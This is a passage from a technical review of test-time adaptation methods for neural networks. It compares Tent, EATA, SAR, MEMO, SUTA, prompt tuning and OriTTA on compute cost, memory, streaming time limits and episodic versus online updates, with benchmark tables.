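A program could instead run the selected images through the network again as a smaller batch. If it selects a share f, the total computation is 1 + f(1 + b), which is less than Tent's only when f is below b/(1 + b). ETA selected 63%, which is above the limit of one half for b = 1. The smaller batch would also have different normalization statistics. Skipping does save time when images arrive one at a time or when a whole batch fails the filter, because the program can then omit the backward pass.

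### Memory

A backward pass also needs memory, because the program must keep intermediate values from the forward pass. BN-adapt has no backward pass, so it can discard each layer's values once later layers no longer need them. In *Supplementary for Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Lee, Das and colleagues compared methods for labelling every pixel of a street scene. They timed the methods on an Nvidia RTX A5000 and calculated memory use from the sizes of the parameters and stored values.

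| Method | Memory (MB, calculated) | Time (ms, measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 2,714 | 529 |
| SWR | 5,969 | 625 |
| CoTTA | 20,276 | 4,499 |

SWR updates all weights and keeps a second model to limit drift. EATA needs only slightly more memory than Tent because its penalty requires one extra value per affine parameter.

Resetting should add little to these figures, because the saved source values of γ and β take up little memory compared with the intermediate values. Augmented copies can add much more, because a program that processes all A copies together has to store about A times as many intermediate values. Processing the copies in smaller groups saves memory but loses some of the speed of parallel computation.

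### When data keep arriving

Most benchmarks deliver the next batch only after the model has finished adapting. Alfarra and colleagues simulated a stream that delivers batches at a constant rate, matched to the speed of the unadapted model. They divided each method's time per batch by the unadapted model's and rounded up to a whole number, C. A method with C = 3 adapts on one batch in three, and a second copy of the model, with the latest adapted parameters, classifies the other two.

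The evaluation covered 15 methods on level-5 ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, using recommended settings and three random seeds. Its "episodic" protocol resets the model only between corruptions, so Tent's runs are online. The table gives average error as a percentage.

| Method | C | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| BN-adapt | 1 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
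| SHOT | 3 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4 | 82.0 |

SAR was more accurate than Tent and SHOT without the limit but less accurate than both with it. The paper attributes EATA's first place partly to its fast filtering, but EATA's C is the same as Tent's. EATA was already 5.3 points better without the limit, so its lead comes mostly from better updates. The paper also states that a variant of BN-adapt beats SAR under the limit, but its results show a lower error for SAR, 63.4% against 66.7%.

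When Tent adapted on only a third of the batches, its lead over BN-adapt shrank from 11.2 to 6.9 points. It kept 62% of its lead because the updates also helped on the batches it skipped.

MEMO and DDA retain nothing from one input to the next. DDA uses a separate image-generating model to clean up each image and leaves the classifier unchanged. Both methods improve predictions only for the inputs they have time to process, so the time limit divides their improvement by C. MEMO's improvement falls from 5.7 points to 5.7/54 = 0.1, as in the table. The same would apply to episodic Tent, for which C would be 4 on the RTX 4080 with K = 1 and a fresh prediction. In TTAB, episodic steps led BN-adapt by at most 2 points on ImageNet-C, and the time limit would reduce that lead to half a point.

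The ranking also depends on how fast the data arrive. SAR beat Tent when data arrived at least eight times slower than the unadapted model could process them, and Tent beat SAR when they arrived at most four times slower. EATA was best at every speed.

A higher learning rate made up for some of the missing updates. On four corruptions, Tent had 56.4% error at a learning rate of 0.0001 without the limit, and 55.9% at 0.0004 with it.

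When Alfarra and colleagues joined the corruptions into one stream without resets, the time limit lowered Tent's average error over 11 orderings of the corruptions from 84.6% to 65.6%, probably because fewer updates meant less drift. The error of EATA, which was already stable, rose from 56.4% to 57.7%.

Running a second copy of the model requires spare hardware. A stricter test omitted the second copy and used random guesses in place of the missing predictions. Tent's error rose to 87.0% and EATA's to 85.3%, both higher than the source model's, while BN-adapt's stayed at 68.5%.

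### Limits in milliseconds and a small computer

*Tempora* also uses a single model, but it sets the arrival interval in milliseconds and lets one batch wait in a buffer. A missed batch counts as wrong. The table gives the percentage of all images classified correctly on level-5 ImageNet-C, with a reset between corruptions. The source model scores 18.2% at every interval.

| Time between batches | BN-adapt | Tent | ETA | SAR |
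|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.9 ms | 30.8 | 16.6 | 18.7 | 7.8 |
| 56.4 ms | 31.7 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| 79.8 ms | 31.7 | 34.9 | 39.2 | 16.6 |
| 112.8 ms | 31.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 24.2 |
| 159.6 ms | 31.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 35.5 |

At the shortest interval, Tent classified only 41% of the batches, so its score could not have exceeded 41% even if every prediction had been correct. As the interval lengthened, Tent's score overtook BN-adapt's between 56 and 80 ms.

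The buffer matters even for BN-adapt, which is only slightly slower than the source model. Without a buffer, BN-adapt narrowly missed the start of every second batch at the shortest interval and scored 15.9%.

Sreeram and colleagues also tested penalties for late answers and limits on total adaptation time, which gave 240 combinations of corruption and time limit. Without a limit, CMF was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions, but it came first in only 29 of the 240 combinations. ETA came first in 103 and Tent in none. All results come from one random seed.

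Only online updating allows a model to adapt for a while and then keep the result, and the limits on total time test this option. Tent stopped updating after eight seconds of adaptation, or about 140 of 781 batches, and still averaged 40.6% over the stream, compared with 42.9% when it never stopped.

With only one second, Tent's average accuracy fell below 1%. The program had discarded the source model's normalization statistics, and 18 batches were too few to estimate reliable new ones for the frozen model. ETA failed in the same way, and keeping the source statistics raised its accuracy on brightness changes from 1.6% to 66.5%. The failure therefore came from the stored statistics, not from γ and β.

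In a test using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, backward passes were relatively more computationally demanding on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer without a powerful graphics card.

| Hardware | Forward pass (ms) | Tent's update (ms) | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 486.6 | 1,330.9 | 2.7 |
| RTX 4080 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Sreeram and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker hardware and to less optimized software for ordinary processors. On this device, Tent takes almost four times as long as BN-adapt, which makes no update, and reaches 79.7% accuracy compared with 77.2%. The calculated time for a one-step episodic prediction is about 2.3 seconds per batch.

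### The cost of keeping state

By definition, an episodic prediction depends only on its own batch, so a program can spread the batches over many machines and process them in any order. The results stay the same as long as each batch contains the same images and any random augmentations use the same seed. To check a disputed prediction, an engineer needs only the source model and its batch.

An online run must process its batches in sequence because each update starts from the previous one. Reproducing a late prediction requires either a saved copy of the parameters and optimizer state or replaying the stream up to that point. With resets every T batches, the replay covers at most T − 1 earlier batches, and someone who has all the data can process the segments between resets in parallel.

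Alfarra and colleagues tested Tent and EATA on 11 corruption orders. Without a time limit, the standard deviation of the error across orders was 16.0 points for Tent and 2.3 for EATA. Random seeds made little difference in most of their experiments, so most of Tent's variation probably comes from the order. A time limit adds another source of variation, because the machine's speed then determines which batches the model adapts on.

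Online updating also needs a separate set of parameters for each stream if the streams have different shifts. These sets take little storage. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 normalized channels, so it has 53,120 affine parameters, or about 0.2 MB at four bytes each. Momentum doubles that, so a thousand streams would need about 0.4 GB. A larger practical problem is that the server has to load the right parameters for every batch and can't simply combine images from different streams. Episodic updating doesn't need stored parameters for each stream, but with batch normalization it should also keep images with different shifts in separate batches.

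## Studies that adapt to one input at a time

Many systems have to process inputs one at a time. A phone that transcribes a voice command can't wait for a batch, and the next command may come from a different speaker in a different room. Most methods for this case therefore restore the source model after every input. Few of these studies compare this with online updating, and many of the methods change parameters other than γ and β.

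### Why one image gives so little to learn from

With two classes, entropy depends on the size of the logit m but not its sign, so any step that lowers the entropy for a single input increases |m|. Unless the step is large enough to change the sign of m, the prediction stays the same, whichever parameters the step changes, and episodic adaptation only makes the model more confident in it.

With more than two classes, the predicted class can change while entropy falls. For example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have entropy 1.08. If the third class loses probability, mostly to the second, the model can reach 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, where entropy is 0.95. The second class can then overtake the first as entropy continues to fall. But Kang and Guo proved that each step would favour the leading class if the logits could move freely, so the predicted class can change only because the logits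 depend on shared parameters.

The normalization statistics are a second problem. A batch-normalization layer can compute a mean over the positions within one image, but near the end of a ResNet-50 each channel has only 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Their mean reflects what the picture shows as much as how fog or noise has changed it. A common remedy mixes the image's statistics with the stored ones:

μ = (N · μ_stored + μ_image)/(N + 1)

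and likewise for the variance. At the usual N = 16, the image has a weight of 1/17. If fog moves a channel's mean from 0 to 0.4, the layer subtracts only 0.024.

*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) ran episodic Tent on single images with these mixed statistics. On ImageNet-R, the statistics alone reduced a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 61.1%, and the entropy step reduced it to 60.0%. On a small vision transformer, the entropy step reduced error by only 0.2 points. These results roughly agree with Wang and colleagues, who wrote that entropy "cannot update episodically on one point at a time".

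### One image with many predictions

Wang and colleagues also report that segmentation is an exception. The model predicts a class for every pixel, so one image supplies a very large number of predictions. These predictions share γ and β, so they constrain an update as a batch of images does.

In one test, a model trained on video game scenes labelled real street photographs. The average overlap between its labelled regions and the true ones was 28.8% without adaptation, 31.4% with BN-adapt, 35.8% with offline Tent, and 36.4% with ten episodic steps on each image.

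Resetting after every image therefore did not hurt performance here. Tent changes only γ and β, so the result applies directly to those parameters. The 0.6-point lead is weak evidence that episodic updating is better, because the episodic model took ten steps on every image and the comparison includes no online run.

### MEMO

A classifier gives only one prediction per image, so MEMO creates more of them from altered copies. For each image, it takes four steps:

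1. It makes 64 copies (32 for small images) with AugMix, which blends simple changes such as rotations and shears.
2. It averages the class probabilities over the copies and computes the entropy of that average.
3. It takes one gradient step on all the network's weights.
4. It classifies the original image with the new weights and then restores the source model.

The entropy of the average differs from the average entropy that Tent minimizes. Suppose that one copy gets a probability of 0.95 for "cat" and another gets 0.95 for "dog", with no other classes. Each prediction has entropy 0.20, so Tent's loss is also 0.20. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each class, with entropy 0.69, the maximum. MEMO can lower its loss only if the copies come to agree. In general,

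H(p̄) = mean of H(pᵢ) + mean of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where pᵢ is the prediction for copy i and p̄ is the average. The first term measures lack of confidence and the second measures disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues compared MEMO with Tent on a ResNet-50 and on RVT, a small vision transformer built for robustness. The ImageNet-C columns show mean corruption error, which is the error on each corruption divided by an older network's error on the same corruption, then averaged over all corruptions. The other columns show error in per cent. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, so the ResNet-50 has 100% error on it.

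| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | RVT, ImageNet-C | RVT, ImageNet-R | RVT, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Average over copies, no update | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Episodic Tent, one image | 70.4 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 47.9 | 50.9 | 74.4 |
| MEMO, one image | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
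| Episodic Tent, batches of 64 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 99.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Online Tent, batches of 64 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |

On the ResNet-50, online Tent's advantage over MEMO depends on how much the images have in common. Tent leads by 15.5 points on ImageNet-C, where every image in a run has the same corruption, but by only 1.1 points on ImageNet-R, which mixes drawings, paintings and other styles. Tent barely helps on ImageNet-A, whose images share no obvious corruption.

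On RVT, MEMO beat online Tent on all three test sets, even though Zhang and colleagues tried several optimizers for Tent on this network. On ImageNet-A, online Tent raised the error by 8.2 points. Part of this increase probably comes from the normalization statistics, because adapting them without a gradient step also raised the error, to 78.3%.

MEMO's loss explains little of its lead over single-image Tent. When Zhang and colleagues minimized the average entropy of the copies instead, RVT's results were 41.2, 44.2 and 69.7, almost the same as with MEMO. Most of the lead must come from other differences, such as using copies at all and updating all the weights. The copies make MEMO far slower than Tent, though using four instead of 64 cuts the time per image by about 90%.

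### Carrying MEMO's updates over

In preliminary experiments, when Zhang and colleagues let MEMO's updates accumulate, the model tended to give every image the same label with maximal confidence. Zhao and colleagues later measured this effect in TTAB. The table gives error in per cent.

| Test set | Source | Episodic MEMO | Online MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3 | 38.1 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.7 | 65.3 | 96.3 |
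| ImageNet-C | 82.4 | 81.3 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 14.2 |
| OfficeHome | 39.2 | 37.6 | 91.3 |
| PACS | 39.5 | 39.4 | 75.5 |

Online MEMO does worse than no adaptation on every test set, even with oracle selection. The gap is small only on CIFAR-10.1, a short test set on which the source model makes few errors. Zhao and colleagues conclude that MEMO works only episodically.

This conclusion doesn't extend to γ and β. In the same benchmark, Tent did better online than episodically on all six sets. MEMO changes every weight, so errors can accumulate in many more ways. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar risk when they ran online Tent on RVT and updated all parameters. The result on ImageNet-C improved from 46.8 to 44.7, but error on ImageNet-R rose from 50.7% to 74.1%. They suggested limiting MEMO to the batch-normalization parameters if its updates carry over from one input to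 the next, but did not test this.

### Speech recognition

A speech recognizer divides a recording into short frames and predicts a character for each, so it makes many predictions for even one sentence. Recognizers also tend to use layer normalization, which needs no batch. Both features make it easier to adapt to a single input in speech recognition than in image classification.

Lin, Li and Lee (2022) introduced SUTA in *Listen, Adapt, Better WER*. SUTA adapts a speech recognizer to one utterance at a time. It updates the source weights for ten steps, transcribes the utterance with the adapted model, and returns to the source weights before the next utterance. It updates only the layer-normalization parameters and the convolutional layers that extract features from the audio. The loss combines entropy, computed only over frames where the model does not predict a blank, with a penalty on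 confusion between classes.

SUTA also divides all logits by a temperature of 2.5 before computing the loss. This matters because it can give confident frames more influence than uncertain ones. In the two-class model, a confident frame with a logit of 6 has a pull of 0.015 without the division, against 0.197 for an uncertain frame with a logit of 1. With the division, the pulls are 0.073 and 0.038. On CHiME-3, a set of noisy recordings, SUTA reduced the word error rate from 31.2% to 25.0% with the temperature but only to 29.9% without it.

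On CHiME-3, Lin and colleagues also varied which parameters the method updates. They tested layer normalization alone, the combination and the whole model, and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

| Parameters updated | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| Layer normalization | 28.8 |
| Feature extractor | 25.1 |
| Both | 25.0 |
| Whole model | 26.7 |

SUTA provides the most useful speech result for judging Tent's parameters. Updating layer normalization alone gave 2.4 of its 6.2 points of improvement, so episodic entropy steps on these parameters help on a single utterance, but most of the improvement requires updating the feature extractor.

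SUTA's gains were also smaller on short recordings. It reduced the word error rate by about 12% in relative terms on recordings under two seconds, compared with about 17.5% on longer ones. A recording of one or two words contains few different characters, so adapting to it is closer to adapting to a single prediction.

Lin and colleagues did not test online updating. *SGEM* (2023) also adapts to one utterance at a time, but computes its loss from the most plausible transcript of the whole utterance instead of from separate frames. Other researchers have since carried updates from one utterance to the next. *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise* (Shao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) mentions a continual "fast-slow" method that builds on SUTA, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* lists AWMC, which prevents collapse during continual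 adaptation. The need for such a safeguard suggests that accumulating updates is risky in speech too.

Shao and colleagues ran online Tent on a ResNet-50 that classifies spoken words from spectrograms. On SpeechCommands, a dataset of 30 spoken words, adaptation raised the error under all three kinds of background noise. This test involves batch-normalization parameters, but without an episodic run we can't tell whether the carried-over updates caused the harm.

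### A spoken-language model

In *SLM-TTA*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied episodic updating to Phi-4-Multimodal, a 5.6-billion-parameter model that takes speech and written instructions and replies in text. They updated all normalization layers and some convolutional layers in the audio encoder, which hold 2.58 million parameters, or about 0.05% of the model. After one, three or five steps, the model answered with its updated parameters and then returned to the source state. Each batch contained five recordings, so this is small-batch rather than strictly single-input adaptation.

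The table shows word error rates on LibriSpeech audiobook recordings with added noise. The filter drops a predicted word or word part from the loss if its probability is below 0.8.

| Entropy loss | No steps | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 5.83 | 5.47 | 5.23 | 5.49 |
| With filter | 5.83 | 5.54 | 5.23 | 4.99 |

Without the filter, the last two steps undid part of the gain. An episodic model can therefore also take too many steps, although the harm does not carry over to the next batch. With echoes as well as noise, the error fell from 32.73% to 26.32%, and the version without the filter did best. The best filter setting depends on the conditions, and Wu and colleagues report the best setting for each test, so their gains are probably somewhat larger than a user would get.

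They didn't run an online version. They also didn't test the normalization layers separately from the convolutional ones, and SUTA's results suggest that the convolutional layers could account for much of the gain.

### Prompts in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with a text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) replaces the words before the class name with adjustable vectors and freezes everything else, including the normalization layers. Its loss is similar to MEMO's. For each image, TPT averages the lowest-entropy predictions among those for the altered copies, takes one step to reduce the entropy of that average, and then resets the vectors. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that TPT improves CLIP's accuracy by 3.6% on average.

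In *DynaPrompt*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested TPT without the reset. On ImageNet-A, this online version at first performed about as well as the episodic one, but its accuracy then dropped quickly and ended near 0%. They also ran an oracle that carried the vectors over but used the true labels to skip every update based on a wrong prediction. The oracle beat both versions. Earlier images therefore held useful information, but updates based on wrong predictions cancelled out its benefit.

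The collapse resembles Tent's on long streams, but errors may affect γ and β differently than they affect prompts. In the experiment by Press and colleagues, Tent still improved when it learned only from misclassified images. However, those images all had the same type of noise, whereas ImageNet-A has no common corruption. We therefore can't tell from these two experiments whether prompts are more sensitive to errors or ImageNet-A is a harder case.

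DynaPrompt (Xiao et al.) keeps several prompts and updates only those that pass two tests on the current image. A prompt must give an entropy no higher than the original prompt's, and its confidence must drop at least as much as the original's when the image is altered. A collapsed prompt easily passes the first test but tends to fail the second, because it gives the same confident answer whatever the image shows. If no prompt passes, the method starts a new one from the original.

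Prompt tuning can raise accuracy while making the model's confidence a poor guide to whether it is right, as Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025) point out in *O-TPT*. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) also warns of overconfident wrong outputs. Episodic Tent should have the same weakness when it predicts after its update, since a reset removes the excess confidence only after the model has answered.

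### Batches of one without a reset after each image

OriTTA, which Hwang and colleagues published in October 2026, takes one image at a time but keeps its updates from one image to the next. Like Tent, it changes only γ and β, but it doesn't minimize entropy. Its targets come from the source model's last layer, which stays frozen. A corruption moves the features entering this layer but not the regions the layer assigns to each class.

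Before the stream begins, the program creates one artificial image per class by adjusting pixels until the source model classifies it confidently. From these images and the last layer's weights, it computes a target point for each class. During the stream, it works as follows:

- An image contributes to the main update only if its features point in roughly the right direction for the predicted class and are among the closest fifth to that class's target.
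- The update turns those features towards the class's direction and pulls them inward if they lie too far out. This counters the shortcut of reducing entropy by inflating the logits.
- A memory keeps one image per predicted class. After every 30 images, the program pulls up to 20 of the stored ones back towards their targets, so that classes absent from the stream don't drift.
- If the model assigns too many of the stored images to one class, the program restores the source model and the original memory.

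The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at level 5, with one image per update and classes in random order.

| Method | ResNet-50, reset at each corruption | ResNet-50, one long stream | ViT-B/16, reset at each corruption | ViT-B/16, one long stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1 | 1.3 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| EATA | 38.2 | 27.3 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| SAR | 35.9 | 12.7 | 57.8 | 59.2 |
| OriTTA | 49.6 | 40.8 | 65.6 | 62.9 |

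In TTAB, unadapted networks of these two types reached about 30% and 33%. Online Tent on single images therefore hurt the group-normalized ResNet-50 but greatly helped the transformer, even after 750,000 consecutive updates. One-step episodic Tent in its default order would have matched the source model on both. So online entropy minimization can work with a batch size of one, but whether it does depends heavily on the network.

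Whether a method fails can depend on the random seed. With the ResNet-50 on fog, Tent ended below 5% accuracy in all 100 runs, each with a different seed. Three newer entropy methods did so in 33% to 66% of runs, while EATA, SAR and OriTTA never did. A test with one or two seeds could easily have missed the failures of those three methods.

OriTTA rarely resets to the source model. When images were grouped by class, it did so an average of 4.6 times per run over the long stream, or about once every 160,000 images. Its reset detector also improved SAR, which minimizes entropy, so the detector is likely to be useful for Tent too. OriTTA's target points are a different objective, so their success is not evidence that entropy minimization works on single images.

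Hwang and colleagues did not test a reset after every image, but the learning rate gives a rough estimate of its effect. On the ResNet-50, the rate is about 0.00003, so a first Adam step changes a γ of 1 by only 0.003%. With a reset after each image, the model would predict almost exactly like the source model. Nearly all of OriTTA's gain must therefore come from updates carried over from earlier images.
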